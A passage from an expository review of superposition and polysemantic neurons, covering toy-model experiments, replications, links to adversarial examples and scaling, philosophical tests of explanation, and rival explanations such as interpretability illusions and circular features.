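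ReLU changes the cost of interference. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, the loss of the ReLU output model is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now causes no error, as in the earlier example of two features in one number. A small positive overlap is also harmless if the bias is negative enough to cancel it. Such a bias also lowers the reading of a feature that is present, and trained models compensate with slightly longer direction vectors.

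Interference then causes errors mainly when several features are present at once, which is rare for sparse features. If 20 features each appear independently on 1% of inputs, about 82% of inputs contain no feature, 17% contain one and fewer than 2% contain two or more.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

The first experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. The linear model gave orthogonal directions to the five most important features and ignored the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them by giving pairs of features opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important ones kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others. A model with 80 features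 and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

Many features change at once in this experiment, so Elhage and colleagues also studied two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs containing each feature from 100% down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. After training, the second feature could be absent from the layer, share the dimension with the first or have it to itself.

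Elhage and colleagues compared the results with the calculated losses of three fixed arrangements, W = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Both the trained models and the calculation showed sharp boundaries between the three outcomes, because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. They call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting into water. For example, if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing the neuron, as in (1, −1), reduces the loss only when each feature is present on fewer than about 18% of inputs (ignoring the bias). When the features are more common, they occur together more often, and the resulting errors in the important feature add more loss than representing the less important one removes.

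Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, again without the bias, in a comment published with the toy-models paper. He confirmed that the best weights often resemble one of the three arrangements, but he also found a fourth. When both features are important and common, the best weights are about (0.71, 0.71). The layer then stores only the sum of the two features, and the model outputs half of that sum as its estimate of each. For equally important features, this arrangement becomes better than the opposite pair once each feature is present on a little under 60% of inputs.

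The fourth arrangement may be partly due to the missing bias. With a bias, a model can give one feature the whole dimension and guess the average for the other, and for equally important features this has exactly the same loss as storing the sum. McGrath also found that some settings have two separate low points in the loss. Training can end in the worse one, so the arrangement of features in a trained network is not always the best available.

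### Fractions of a dimension

In the next experiment, the network had 30 dimensions for representing 400 equally important features. The number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at one half as sparsity increased over a wide range. Elhage and colleagues had expected no particular structure, but the features had settled into opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

To measure each feature's share, they defined its dimensionality:

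Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with a direction of length 1 has a dimensionality of 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. In an opposite pair, each feature's dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. In the triangle that stored three colours in a plane, each overlap is −0.5, so each feature's dimensionality is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds.

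The features of the trained models clustered at a few such fractions:

| Dimensionality | Arrangement | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism | 8 | 3 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. The large model's features formed small groups like these, at right angles to one another, so a feature could interfere only with members of its own group. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle and an opposite pair. Their dimensionalities add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions.

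Scherlis and colleagues, some of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed this idea in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). They call a feature's share its capacity, which Shi and colleagues note is the same quantity as Elhage's dimensionality. A feature with a capacity of one has a dimension to itself, and a feature with a capacity of zero isn't represented. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so superposition becomes a constrained optimisation problem of dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features to make the loss as low as possible. Capacity describes only the geometry, and as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit the loss or show whether a network uses a feature.

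In the Redwood work, Kshitij Sachan replicated the phase diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other nonlinear functions in place of ReLU. Some functions seem to produce more polysemanticity than others on the same data.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the geometry. It proves that when a toy model uses all its capacity, its features divide into groups in orthogonal subspaces. Each group forms a tight frame, meaning that its directions cover every part of its subspace equally. The pairs, polygons and antiprisms in the original experiments are all tight frames of this kind.

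The groupings also depend on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always appear together tend to get orthogonal directions. If there is no room for that, they get neighboring directions, and if there is even less room, the model stores only a mixture of them. Features that never appear together tend to get opposite directions. In one model with ten dimensions and two bundles of ten features each, the features within a bundle were orthogonal, and nearly all the overlap was between the bundles. This makes sense because overlap does little harm between features that rarely occur together.

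### Thousands of features

These results come from models with few features and might not hold with many more. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU output model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present in each input. In narrow layers, the features split into a group with directions of similar length and a group with almost no direction, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the layer was widened, the first group grew steadily until it included every feature. At every width, the layer represented more features than it had dimensions.

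The changes described earlier are still sudden for a single feature, which is either represented or not, but in a large model the number of represented features rises gradually. The width needed to give every feature a direction is roughly proportional to the number of features present at once, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Below that width, most of the error comes from missing features, and widening the layer helps only a little. Above it, the error is inversely proportional to the width. More common features get directions first.

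Guo and colleagues predicted these losses well by treating the directions of the represented features as almost random, without assuming any pentagons or tetrahedra. These shapes seem to matter most with only a few features and dimensions. In a comment on the original paper, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah wrote that the shapes often become cleaner with longer training and with more features competing for space.

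Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied how many features can be present at once before the simple ReLU decoder fails. They treated each feature as either present or absent, and asked only whether the decoder identifies the right ones. For n features in d dimensions, they proved that well-chosen directions allow up to about d/log n features at once for nearly all random combinations. If the decoder has to work for every combination, the limit they proved is only about √d. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, these limits are around 700 and 100. The proofs use a slightly negative bias to remove interference, as trained models do.

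### Ten features and five neurons

None of these experiments involves neurons in the strict sense, because the hidden layer h has no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to each number in the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This gives the layer a privileged basis, and W shows which features each neuron responds to. A neuron with one large weight is monosemantic, and a neuron with several is polysemantic.

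The network had ten features and five neurons, with each feature 75% as important as the one before. Such small networks are hard to train well, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. The best networks changed as follows:

| Share of inputs with each feature | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
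| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The central result for explaining polysemantic neurons is that the same architecture, trained the same way, produces only monosemantic neurons when features are common, only polysemantic neurons when they are rare, and both kinds in one layer in between. Before this, it was hard to explain why a curve detector and a cat-and-car neuron would exist in the same network. Here the difference comes from the sparsity and importance of the features. The networks with polysemantic neurons are the best of a thousand attempts, so it is hard to dismiss the mixing as an accident of training.

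The polysemantic neurons follow recognisable codes. In the second row of the table, the three most important features have their own neurons, and the next three share the other two. Of these, one raises both neurons, one raises the first and lowers the second, and one does the reverse. At 12%, one neuron distinguishes important features from unimportant ones, and the other polysemantic neurons identify the specific feature. When features are rarest, each of the ten features corresponds to its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Each neuron then responds to four features, but the combination of active neurons still identifies the feature if only one is present.

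Elhage and colleagues admit that this model has a serious weakness. Its task is only to copy the input, and a ReLU in the hidden layer does not help with copying. If the hidden neurons have a bias, training makes it positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where ReLU has no effect. Even without a bias, a network with enough features can imitate one by averaging over many of them, so the experiment works partly because the network is so small. It shows that neurons can become polysemantic when a privileged basis is forced on the network, whereas real networks have nonlinear functions because their computations need them.

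### Absolute values with forty neurons

Elhage and colleagues therefore chose a task that requires the hidden ReLU. The features now take values between −1 and 1 when present, and the network must output the absolute value of each, so that −0.4 becomes 0.4. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

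The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons. If no features shared neurons, the network could handle 20 features. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before, so the first 20 accounted for about 99% of total importance. The network could now use different weights on the way in and on the way out.

When each feature was present on 30% of inputs or more, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and dealt with the less important features, while the neurons for the most important features remained mostly monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons became more numerous at 1%, and by 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. (The researchers judged how polysemantic each neuron was by eye, from a plot of its weights.)

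Many of the neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. The main feature produces almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the other features produce only weaker ones. This matches what Elhage and colleagues had seen in language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at weaker ones.

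They also worked out how one of the networks computes with shared neurons. Suppose a neuron multiplies feature A by 2 and feature B by −0.5, and its output weights are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2. The output for A is correct, at 1, but the output for B is 4 when it should be 0. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is 0.5. The output for B is correct, at 1, and the output for A is only 0.25 too high. The uneven weights keep the error in A's output small but allow a large error in B's.

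A second neuron corrects the error in B. It responds to A and pushes the output for B below zero, which the final ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. This arrangement again relies on the fact that negative interference causes little error. It also shows why studying polysemantic neurons one at a time can be misleading. The first neuron's weights seem to make A evidence for B, and they make sense only together with the second neuron, which cancels that effect.

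The experiment showed that a network can learn to compute with polysemantic neurons as well as store features in them. It did not measure how much extra computation they provide. Making the features sparser changes the task, so losses at different levels of sparsity can't be compared. Absolute value is also an unusually simple function that treats each feature separately. Shi and colleagues report that for some families of harder tasks, computing the results takes more neurons than storing them.

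### Replications and real networks

The basic results were easy to reproduce. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI wrote in their comment on the paper that they repeated the first experiments and the clustering at fixed fractions "with very little fuss". McGrath and Sachan replicated the first experiments and the phase diagrams, and Spencer Becker-Kahn independently repeated some of the main results. The replication that matters most for polysemantic neurons is Marius Hobbhahn's, which repeated the experiments with ten features and five neurons and reported identical findings. None of them listed the absolute-value task among the results they reproduced.

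Replicating the toy model results does not show that real networks behave the same way. Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition, a division into monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes, which they found almost "too elegant to be true". They had similar doubts about the sudden jumps during training, when features switched from one fraction of a dimension to another and the loss dropped.

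Those expectations look reasonable. The shapes depend on fairly special conditions, while the advantage of sharing comes from combining sparse features with a nonlinear function, and it persists with 10,000 features. But the argument still depends on assumptions about the features. The researchers made the toy features sparse and more numerous than the neurons, and nobody knew how sparse or how important the features of a real network were. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating these as an open problem.

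Their results also don't mean that a network with enough neurons will automatically keep its features apart. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer built toy models with only monosemantic neurons by providing enough neurons for each feature to have its own and by changing the starting weights and the training method. In at least some cases, this didn't seem to reduce performance.

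## What the concept makes sense of

The toy experiments show that a network can learn superposition and benefit from it. Whether the concept also helps researchers understand real networks depends partly on what understanding requires. In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences, at least in outline, without exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as tiny moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

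*Understanding Physics* (2021) describes how De Regt defends this criterion. He imagines an oracle that gives the same correct predictions as a physical theory but hides how it reaches them. Scientists would still want to know how the oracle works. An oracle for InceptionV1 might correctly report that neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and cars and that another neuron responds only to curves, but nobody could use those reports to work out what a third neuron would probably respond to.

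The criterion is fairly lenient. *Understanding Physics* objects that it lets in too many theories, including textbook quantum mechanics, and also requires a mechanism, meaning parts whose interactions produce the phenomenon. Superposition meets this stricter standard quite well, at least in toy models, where one can trace through the weights how one feature interferes with another and how ReLU removes the interference.

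A second test is unification, or how well an explanation ties together observations that seemed separate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a formula for this. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they define co-explanation as

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of one half. If it makes them independent, the probability of both is one quarter and the score is zero. If it implies that either both occur or neither does, the probability of both is one half and the score is log 2, or one bit. Unification is the average of this score over the data one might observe.

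Nobody has worked out such probabilities for superposition, so one can only apply the test informally, by checking whether the observations follow from the same few assumptions or each needs separate assumptions. The shared assumptions are that useful features outnumber neurons, most features are sparse, some matter more than others, and a nonlinear function can remove small amounts of interference.

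### Why cats share a neuron with cars

Interference is most harmful when two features that share a neuron are present at once, so the best feature to pair with a cat feature is one that seldom appears with cats. People will often find such a pair unrelated, probably because they associate things they see together.

Researchers described 4e:55 in 2017, and Olah and colleagues proposed superposition three years later to account for neurons like it, so the concept did not predict them. But it does more than restate the puzzle of why one neuron responds to unrelated features. It explains the grouping by how seldom the features occur together, which can be true of related features as well. For example, a daytime sky and a night sky hardly ever appear in the same photograph, so they would also be good candidates to share a neuron, though a neuron that responded to both would not seem strange. One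 could test this explanation by counting how often the features of a mixed neuron occur together in the training data.

Superposition may lead separately trained networks to mix features in similar ways, although the evidence comes only from toy models. In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the pattern of co-occurrence strongly influenced which features shared space, so networks trained on similar data may form similar mixtures. This limits a method they considered for finding polysemantic neurons, which was to compare networks. If each network mixed its features at random, a real feature would turn up again in other networks and a random mixture would not. But if networks form similar mixtures, finding a neuron in several of them would not prove that it is monosemantic.

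### Why some neurons stay pure

When features share dimensions, the resulting errors do the most harm if the features are important and common. Such features should therefore have their own dimensions, and these tend to be neurons when a nonlinear function acts on each neuron.

Superposition fits the earlier finding that curve detectors exist alongside polysemantic neurons. It also fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. Early layers detect things like edges, which are in nearly every photograph, while later layers detect things like floppy ears, which are in few.

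However, they already knew about this pattern when they made the comparison. Depth also changes much besides sparsity, including the number of different features to represent, so the pattern provides only modest support.

### Strong responses and weak ones

Many neurons in language models appear to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 for a main feature and 0.2 for each of five others, with each feature present on 1% of inputs and its value, when present, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we ignore the rare inputs with more than one feature, only the main feature can push the activation above 0.2. Activations below 0.2 come from the main feature on 0.2% of inputs and from the other five on 5%. The main feature therefore accounts for all of the activations above 0.2 but only about 4% of those below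 it.

A researcher who looked at the twenty examples that activate the neuron most strongly would see a neuron that appears to respond to a single feature. Beyond superposition, this explanation requires only uneven weights, which protect the more important feature from interference by the less important ones. Training produced such weights in the absolute-value networks, although no one had specified them.

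This was also known beforehand, from earlier work on language models, but it supports the concept better than the cat-and-car neuron does because nobody had designed superposition to account for it. Elhage and colleagues call the match "only suggestive", and there are two reasons to agree. First, strong responses can look clean even in an unremarkable neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Second, neuron 4e:55 responds strongly to both cats and cars. Superposition allows for such a neuron if its features have similar weights, so it makes clean peaks likely under some conditions, not in general.

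### Language and vision

Neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rarer in language models than in vision models. Superposition can explain this, because many of the features a language model needs are rare. Most photographs contain curves, but a language model knows about a great many people, places and phrases that almost never come up. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Two independent features that rare would occur together about once in a trillion tokens, so they could share neurons and almost never interfere with each other.

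The same reasoning applies to language models. The first feed-forward layer may have to identify which language a word belongs to, such as whether "die" is the English verb or a word in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Each combination of word and language is rare, and Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in this layer are often extremely polysemantic.

The derivation is easy, but the observation is the weakest of the four. It rests on the researchers' experience with models up to 2022, not on a count using the same measure for both kinds of network. The existing numbers don't settle whether it is true. InceptionV1 has no scores comparable to OpenAI's explanation scores for GPT-2 XL, and the *NeuronScope* counts for three language models differ by a factor of two. A fair comparison would also have to account for the two kinds of network differing in architecture as well as in the sparsity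 of their features.

### Loss and width

Researchers have also used superposition to explain patterns beyond single neurons, such as scaling laws, in which the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow. If feature directions are spread roughly at random in m dimensions, their typical overlap is about 1/√m. The squared error from interference is then proportional to 1/m, so doubling a layer's width should halve it. If every feature had its own dimension, widening the layer would help only by making room for more features, and the improvement would depend on how much those features mattered.

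Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *NeuronScope*, connected this argument to measurements of loss and width in openly available language models. Shi and colleagues review the work and its limits. The 1/m rate assumes that the learned directions spread evenly through the space, and simulations of the toy model support this assumption. For the real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature and examined only the language-model head, the last step, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token.

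Scaling laws were already known, but superposition predicts a definite rate. That is a more demanding prediction than "some neurons will be mixed", and it could easily have failed. Its success supports superposition in the head, but the polysemantic neurons that puzzled people are in the intermediate layers, where features are presumably not single tokens.

### Small changes that add up

Superposition also suggests how adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that cause mistakes, could work. A feature's direction might overlap by 0.1 with those of 300 other features. An ordinary input contains few of these other features. One with a value of 1 adds an error of 0.1, which a slightly negative bias can remove.

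An attacker can instead change all 300 at once, each in whichever direction raises the reading. Changing the target feature by 0.05 and each of the others by 0.005 raises the reading by 0.05 + 300 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.2. As a vector, the whole change has a length of 0.1. Without overlap, a change of that length could raise the reading by at most 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues tested how vulnerable their toy models were to adversarial changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training models to resist such attacks reduced superposition, but removing it entirely required attacks 80% as large as the input.

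Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that pass their input through a narrow layer. They used the directions that represent a classifier's categories to calculate which small change to the input would be most damaging, then ran ordinary attacks, which search for a damaging change step by step. The calculated changes nearly coincided with those the attacks found, with overlaps of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks designed for one model also worked better on another when the two arranged their directions more similarly, and their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the data forced the arrangements to agree. When the layer was wide enough for every category to have its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

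This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability in small models. The evidence from deep networks is weaker. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the bottleneck layer got narrower, but this is a correlation, and their analysis treats the image categories as the features. They leave open whether superposition is necessary for the vulnerability.

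Two other groups got results that are hard to reconcile. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, training against attacks lowered the number of features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of features in trained networks and found that the number could rise as networks became more robust. Shi and colleagues note that the two groups measured different things. Adversarial examples also have respectable explanations that don't involve superposition, and Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the phenomenon their own explanation covers.

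### Whether it explains too easily

Superposition can seem too flexible an explanation, because it fits pure neurons, mixed neurons and neurons that are pure only at their peaks. One can conclude that a pure neuron's feature must have been important, or that a mixed neuron's features must have been sparse. Related features, such as "December" and "Christmas", can also share a neuron, because the interference then helps. This raises the question of which neuron would count as evidence against the concept.

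A review of De Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* raises much the same worry about his general account, which requires an explanation to be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the observations. A just-so story, invented afterwards to fit the observations, could meet all three requirements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore value two further qualities, precision and being hard to vary. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions on some outcomes and so rules out others. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. The claim that important features get their own neurons is easy to vary if anyone can decide afterwards which features were important.

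The theory specifies the conditions under which a model should or should not use superposition. In the toy models, the researchers set the sparsity and importance of features before training, and the outcome changed roughly where the calculation predicted. The theory also predicts that a purely linear model should never gain by representing more features than it has dimensions, and that a layer whose features are always present should not use superposition. A counterexample to either prediction would have seriously undermined the theory.

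This answers the objection for toy models, but only partly for real networks, because nobody has an independent list of their features with the sparsity and importance of each. Sparsity is easier to measure than importance, because one can label photographs for curves or dog breeds and count how often each appears. As long as people infer importance from whether a feature has its own neuron, the explanation is circular.

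A better test would be Elhage and colleagues' prediction that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, which they made before anyone had examined such models. An ordinary layer computes every neuron for every input, so the computation for a neuron dedicated to a rare feature is nearly always wasted. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each input. In the ideal case, where only active neurons require computation, replacing one neuron for five features with five dedicated neurons would take no more computation and would remove the interference.

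Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. The closest is an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, most of all where neurons had been carrying many features. These results are consistent with sharing being a compromise forced by a lack of neurons. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, and the experiment did not make the architectural change that the prediction is about.

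### Intelligible and true

Superposition does well on both tests. Someone who understands it can derive all four observations in a few steps from the same small set of assumptions, although this doesn't show that superposition occurs in any real network.

Philosophers disagree about how much that matters for understanding. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding does not require truth, since scientists often gain it from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. For him, understanding depends on whether they can use a theory to predict how a system will behave. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, treat intelligibility and truth as separate conditions, noting that a person can become an expert in astrology while thinking that it is fantasy. They require both conditions for the fullest understanding.

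De Regt's view explains how the toy models can be useful even though they are unrealistic. But interpretability researchers want to know what a particular network is doing, and an intelligible account of the wrong mechanism would mislead them. If a layer had no more features than neurons, but training had rotated the features' directions away from the neuron axes, its neurons would still be polysemantic. The superposition account, with its scarce neurons and rare features, would be just as easy to follow, but researchers who accepted it would look for extra features that did not exist.

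## Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

The usual reason for thinking that a real network uses superposition is that it has polysemantic neurons. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The neurons really respond to several unrelated things.
2. Each of these things is a feature with a single direction of its own.
3. If a layer had at least as many neurons as features, each feature's direction would line up with a neuron.
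4. No two features would then line up with the same neuron.

If all four hold, a layer with a polysemantic neuron must have more features than neurons. But any of them could be false, and then a neuron could look polysemantic even in a layer with more neurons than features.

### Patterns along random directions

Researchers usually decide what a neuron responds to by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable the patterns found this way are. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018. These came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages for a question-answering task, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer produces for a marker representing the whole sentence.

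They then picked the ten sentences with the highest values for one of these numbers, which they called a neuron, or along a random direction. Two annotators looked for a property shared by the ten sentences in each set. Some sets instead held ten sentences drawn at random, and the annotators didn't know which. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets (14%).

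The patterns also changed with the collection. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of a song, the top Wikipedia passages began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Pooling the collections would make these neurons look polysemantic, but random directions, which there is no particular reason to expect the network to use, also produced coherent patterns.

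Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the apparent polysemanticity of BERT's neurons to how the model arranges sentences in activation space. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the furthest points in almost any direction tend to be a cluster of similar sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest cluster differs between datasets. A neuron can therefore seem to have several unrelated meanings because of where the data lie, regardless of how the network uses that neuron.

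This is a serious warning about method, but it is weaker evidence about the neurons that superposition was meant to explain. No function like ReLU acts separately on the 768 numbers in BERT's final output, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The researchers looked at two earlier layers only informally. In AlexNet, by contrast, a random rotation worsened the match with visual concepts.

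A neuron that detects a single word can also look polysemantic if the word has several meanings and researchers sort the neuron's inputs by meaning. For example, a neuron that activates for both river banks and savings banks may just detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier work on polysemantic neurons had not checked whether the inputs share a word form. It introduces a score for this effect in single feed-forward neurons and uses interventions to separate neurons that distinguish a word's senses from neurons that don't.

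To tell a misread neuron from a polysemantic one, researchers can repeat the reading on random directions in the same layer, use several datasets and check for shared words. Most published counts of polysemantic neurons didn't include these tests. For example, the 3.6 patterns per neuron that Geva and colleagues found are hard to interpret without the same count for random directions. But misreading is a poor explanation for neuron 4e:55, because cats and cars share no word form and optimization produced detailed images of both without relying on a collection of photographs.

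### Circles instead of lines

Even if a neuron's responses are real, it may be wrong to count each as a feature with its own direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need two or more dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude, for example, might split into two independent features. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week don't split this way, and the points for the days lie in order around a circle.

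Representing the days of the week as points on a circle can make a neuron look polysemantic. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and a neuron's axis points from its centre towards Monday. The neuron's reading is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. If each day is a feature, there are seven features in two dimensions, which looks like superposition with a lot of interference. But if the whole circle is one two-dimensional feature, two dimensions are enough to represent it, and the overlap between Monday and Tuesday reflects the fact that they are neighbours rather than an error.

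So it matters whether the network uses the circle as a unit, and Engels and colleagues tested this. They gave models sums such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations of day and number. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right, respectively. The researchers then moved the model's point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the layer's activation at that word with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

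They also moved the point to places inside and outside the circle where no day lies, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The phrase "very late on Monday" landed closer to Tuesday than "Monday" did. This is good evidence that Mistral uses the circle as a single unit when it does these sums. Finding a circle would not have been enough to show this, because GPT-2 has one too and got only 8 of the 49 day questions right.

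The premise that every feature has a single direction is therefore false, but the superposition hypothesis can be widened to do without it. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are the sum of many more sparse features than there are dimensions, and that each feature occupies a small subspace nearly at right angles to the others. Weekdays could have one plane and months another, and the planes could overlap slightly, as single directions do. A neuron could then respond to both Monday and something unrelated.

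The circle might itself result from superposition. When Prieto and colleagues gave correlated features too few dimensions in toy models, some of the features formed rings like those in language models. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the interpretation of the circles as contested. Moving a point around the circle shows that the model uses it, but not why it formed. One could train the same model with wider layers and see whether the days spread out into separate directions. If they still formed a ring, lack of space would be a less likely cause.

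Engels and colleagues found few interpretable shapes of this kind and don't know whether few exist or their method misses them. A circle explains neurons that respond to related things, like neighbouring days, much better than it explains a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Some representations may not be linear even in this wider sense. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes an experiment by the research company Conjecture in which scaling all the activations of one InceptionV1 layer changed the network's label for a photograph from "cougar" to "fire screen". If features were directions, scaling should make each feature stronger without changing which features are present. However, later layers add fixed constants to their sums, so scaling could change the label even if the features were linear.

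### Directions that cross the neuron axes

A layer can also have enough neurons and still spread each feature over several of them, as in the rotated cat-and-car layer. However, ReLU makes an exact rotation like this hard to arrange. No activation is negative after ReLU, so if a feature sometimes occurs alone with a positive value, its direction can't have any negative entries. The overlap between two such directions is a sum of products that are all zero or positive, and it is zero only if the two features have no neuron in common. Features at right angles would then leave every neuron monosemantic. (This assumes that the activations are exactly the sum of the feature directions.)

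The explanation still works if the directions don't have to be at right angles. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0.5) and "car" has (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both features, and neither direction has a negative component. As with the earlier pair of directions 60° apart, weighted sums of the activations recover both values exactly, and mixing the features doesn't reduce the number of neurons needed.

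*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons why training might produce such a layer. Training might stop at a solution that works well but mixes features unnecessarily. It might also use one neuron for two correlated features. Datasets contain correlations that people don't notice, such as traces of a particular camera or of photo editing, so features that seem unrelated to us may be related in the data. According to the essay, this probably doesn't explain the clearest cases in language models.

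The calculation itself might also require a mixture. A network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and build each square out of ReLU pieces. The essay reports a network with four neurons that learned roughly this. A neuron that responds to x + y activates when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to someone who varies x and y separately. But the problem has only two dimensions, and one could say that x + y and x − y are its natural features.

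Counting the features that researchers can recover would separate all these cases from superposition, since only superposition allows more features than neurons. Standard methods such as principal component analysis can't settle this, because they never return more directions than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders can, which is one reason researchers turned to them. However, Barez and colleagues warn that such methods can find interpretable features even in a layer without superposition, so researchers also have to show that the network's own features outnumber its neurons.

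### Two features on one neuron by chance

Even if every feature lines up with a neuron, two features may end up on the same neuron while other neurons go unused. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to chance events in training. The preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates it in a variant of the ReLU output model with n features and m neurons, where m is at least n. The network has no biases and receives only one feature at a time. Training uses L1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the activations, which pushes the network to use few neurons for each feature.

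The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ|Wᵢₖ|]

The first two terms are feature benefit and interference, as before, with the second covering every other feature j. The third is the penalty. Wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two features can come to share a neuron as follows:

1. **Random start.** Each feature begins with small random weights to all the neurons, and one of these weights happens to be the largest.
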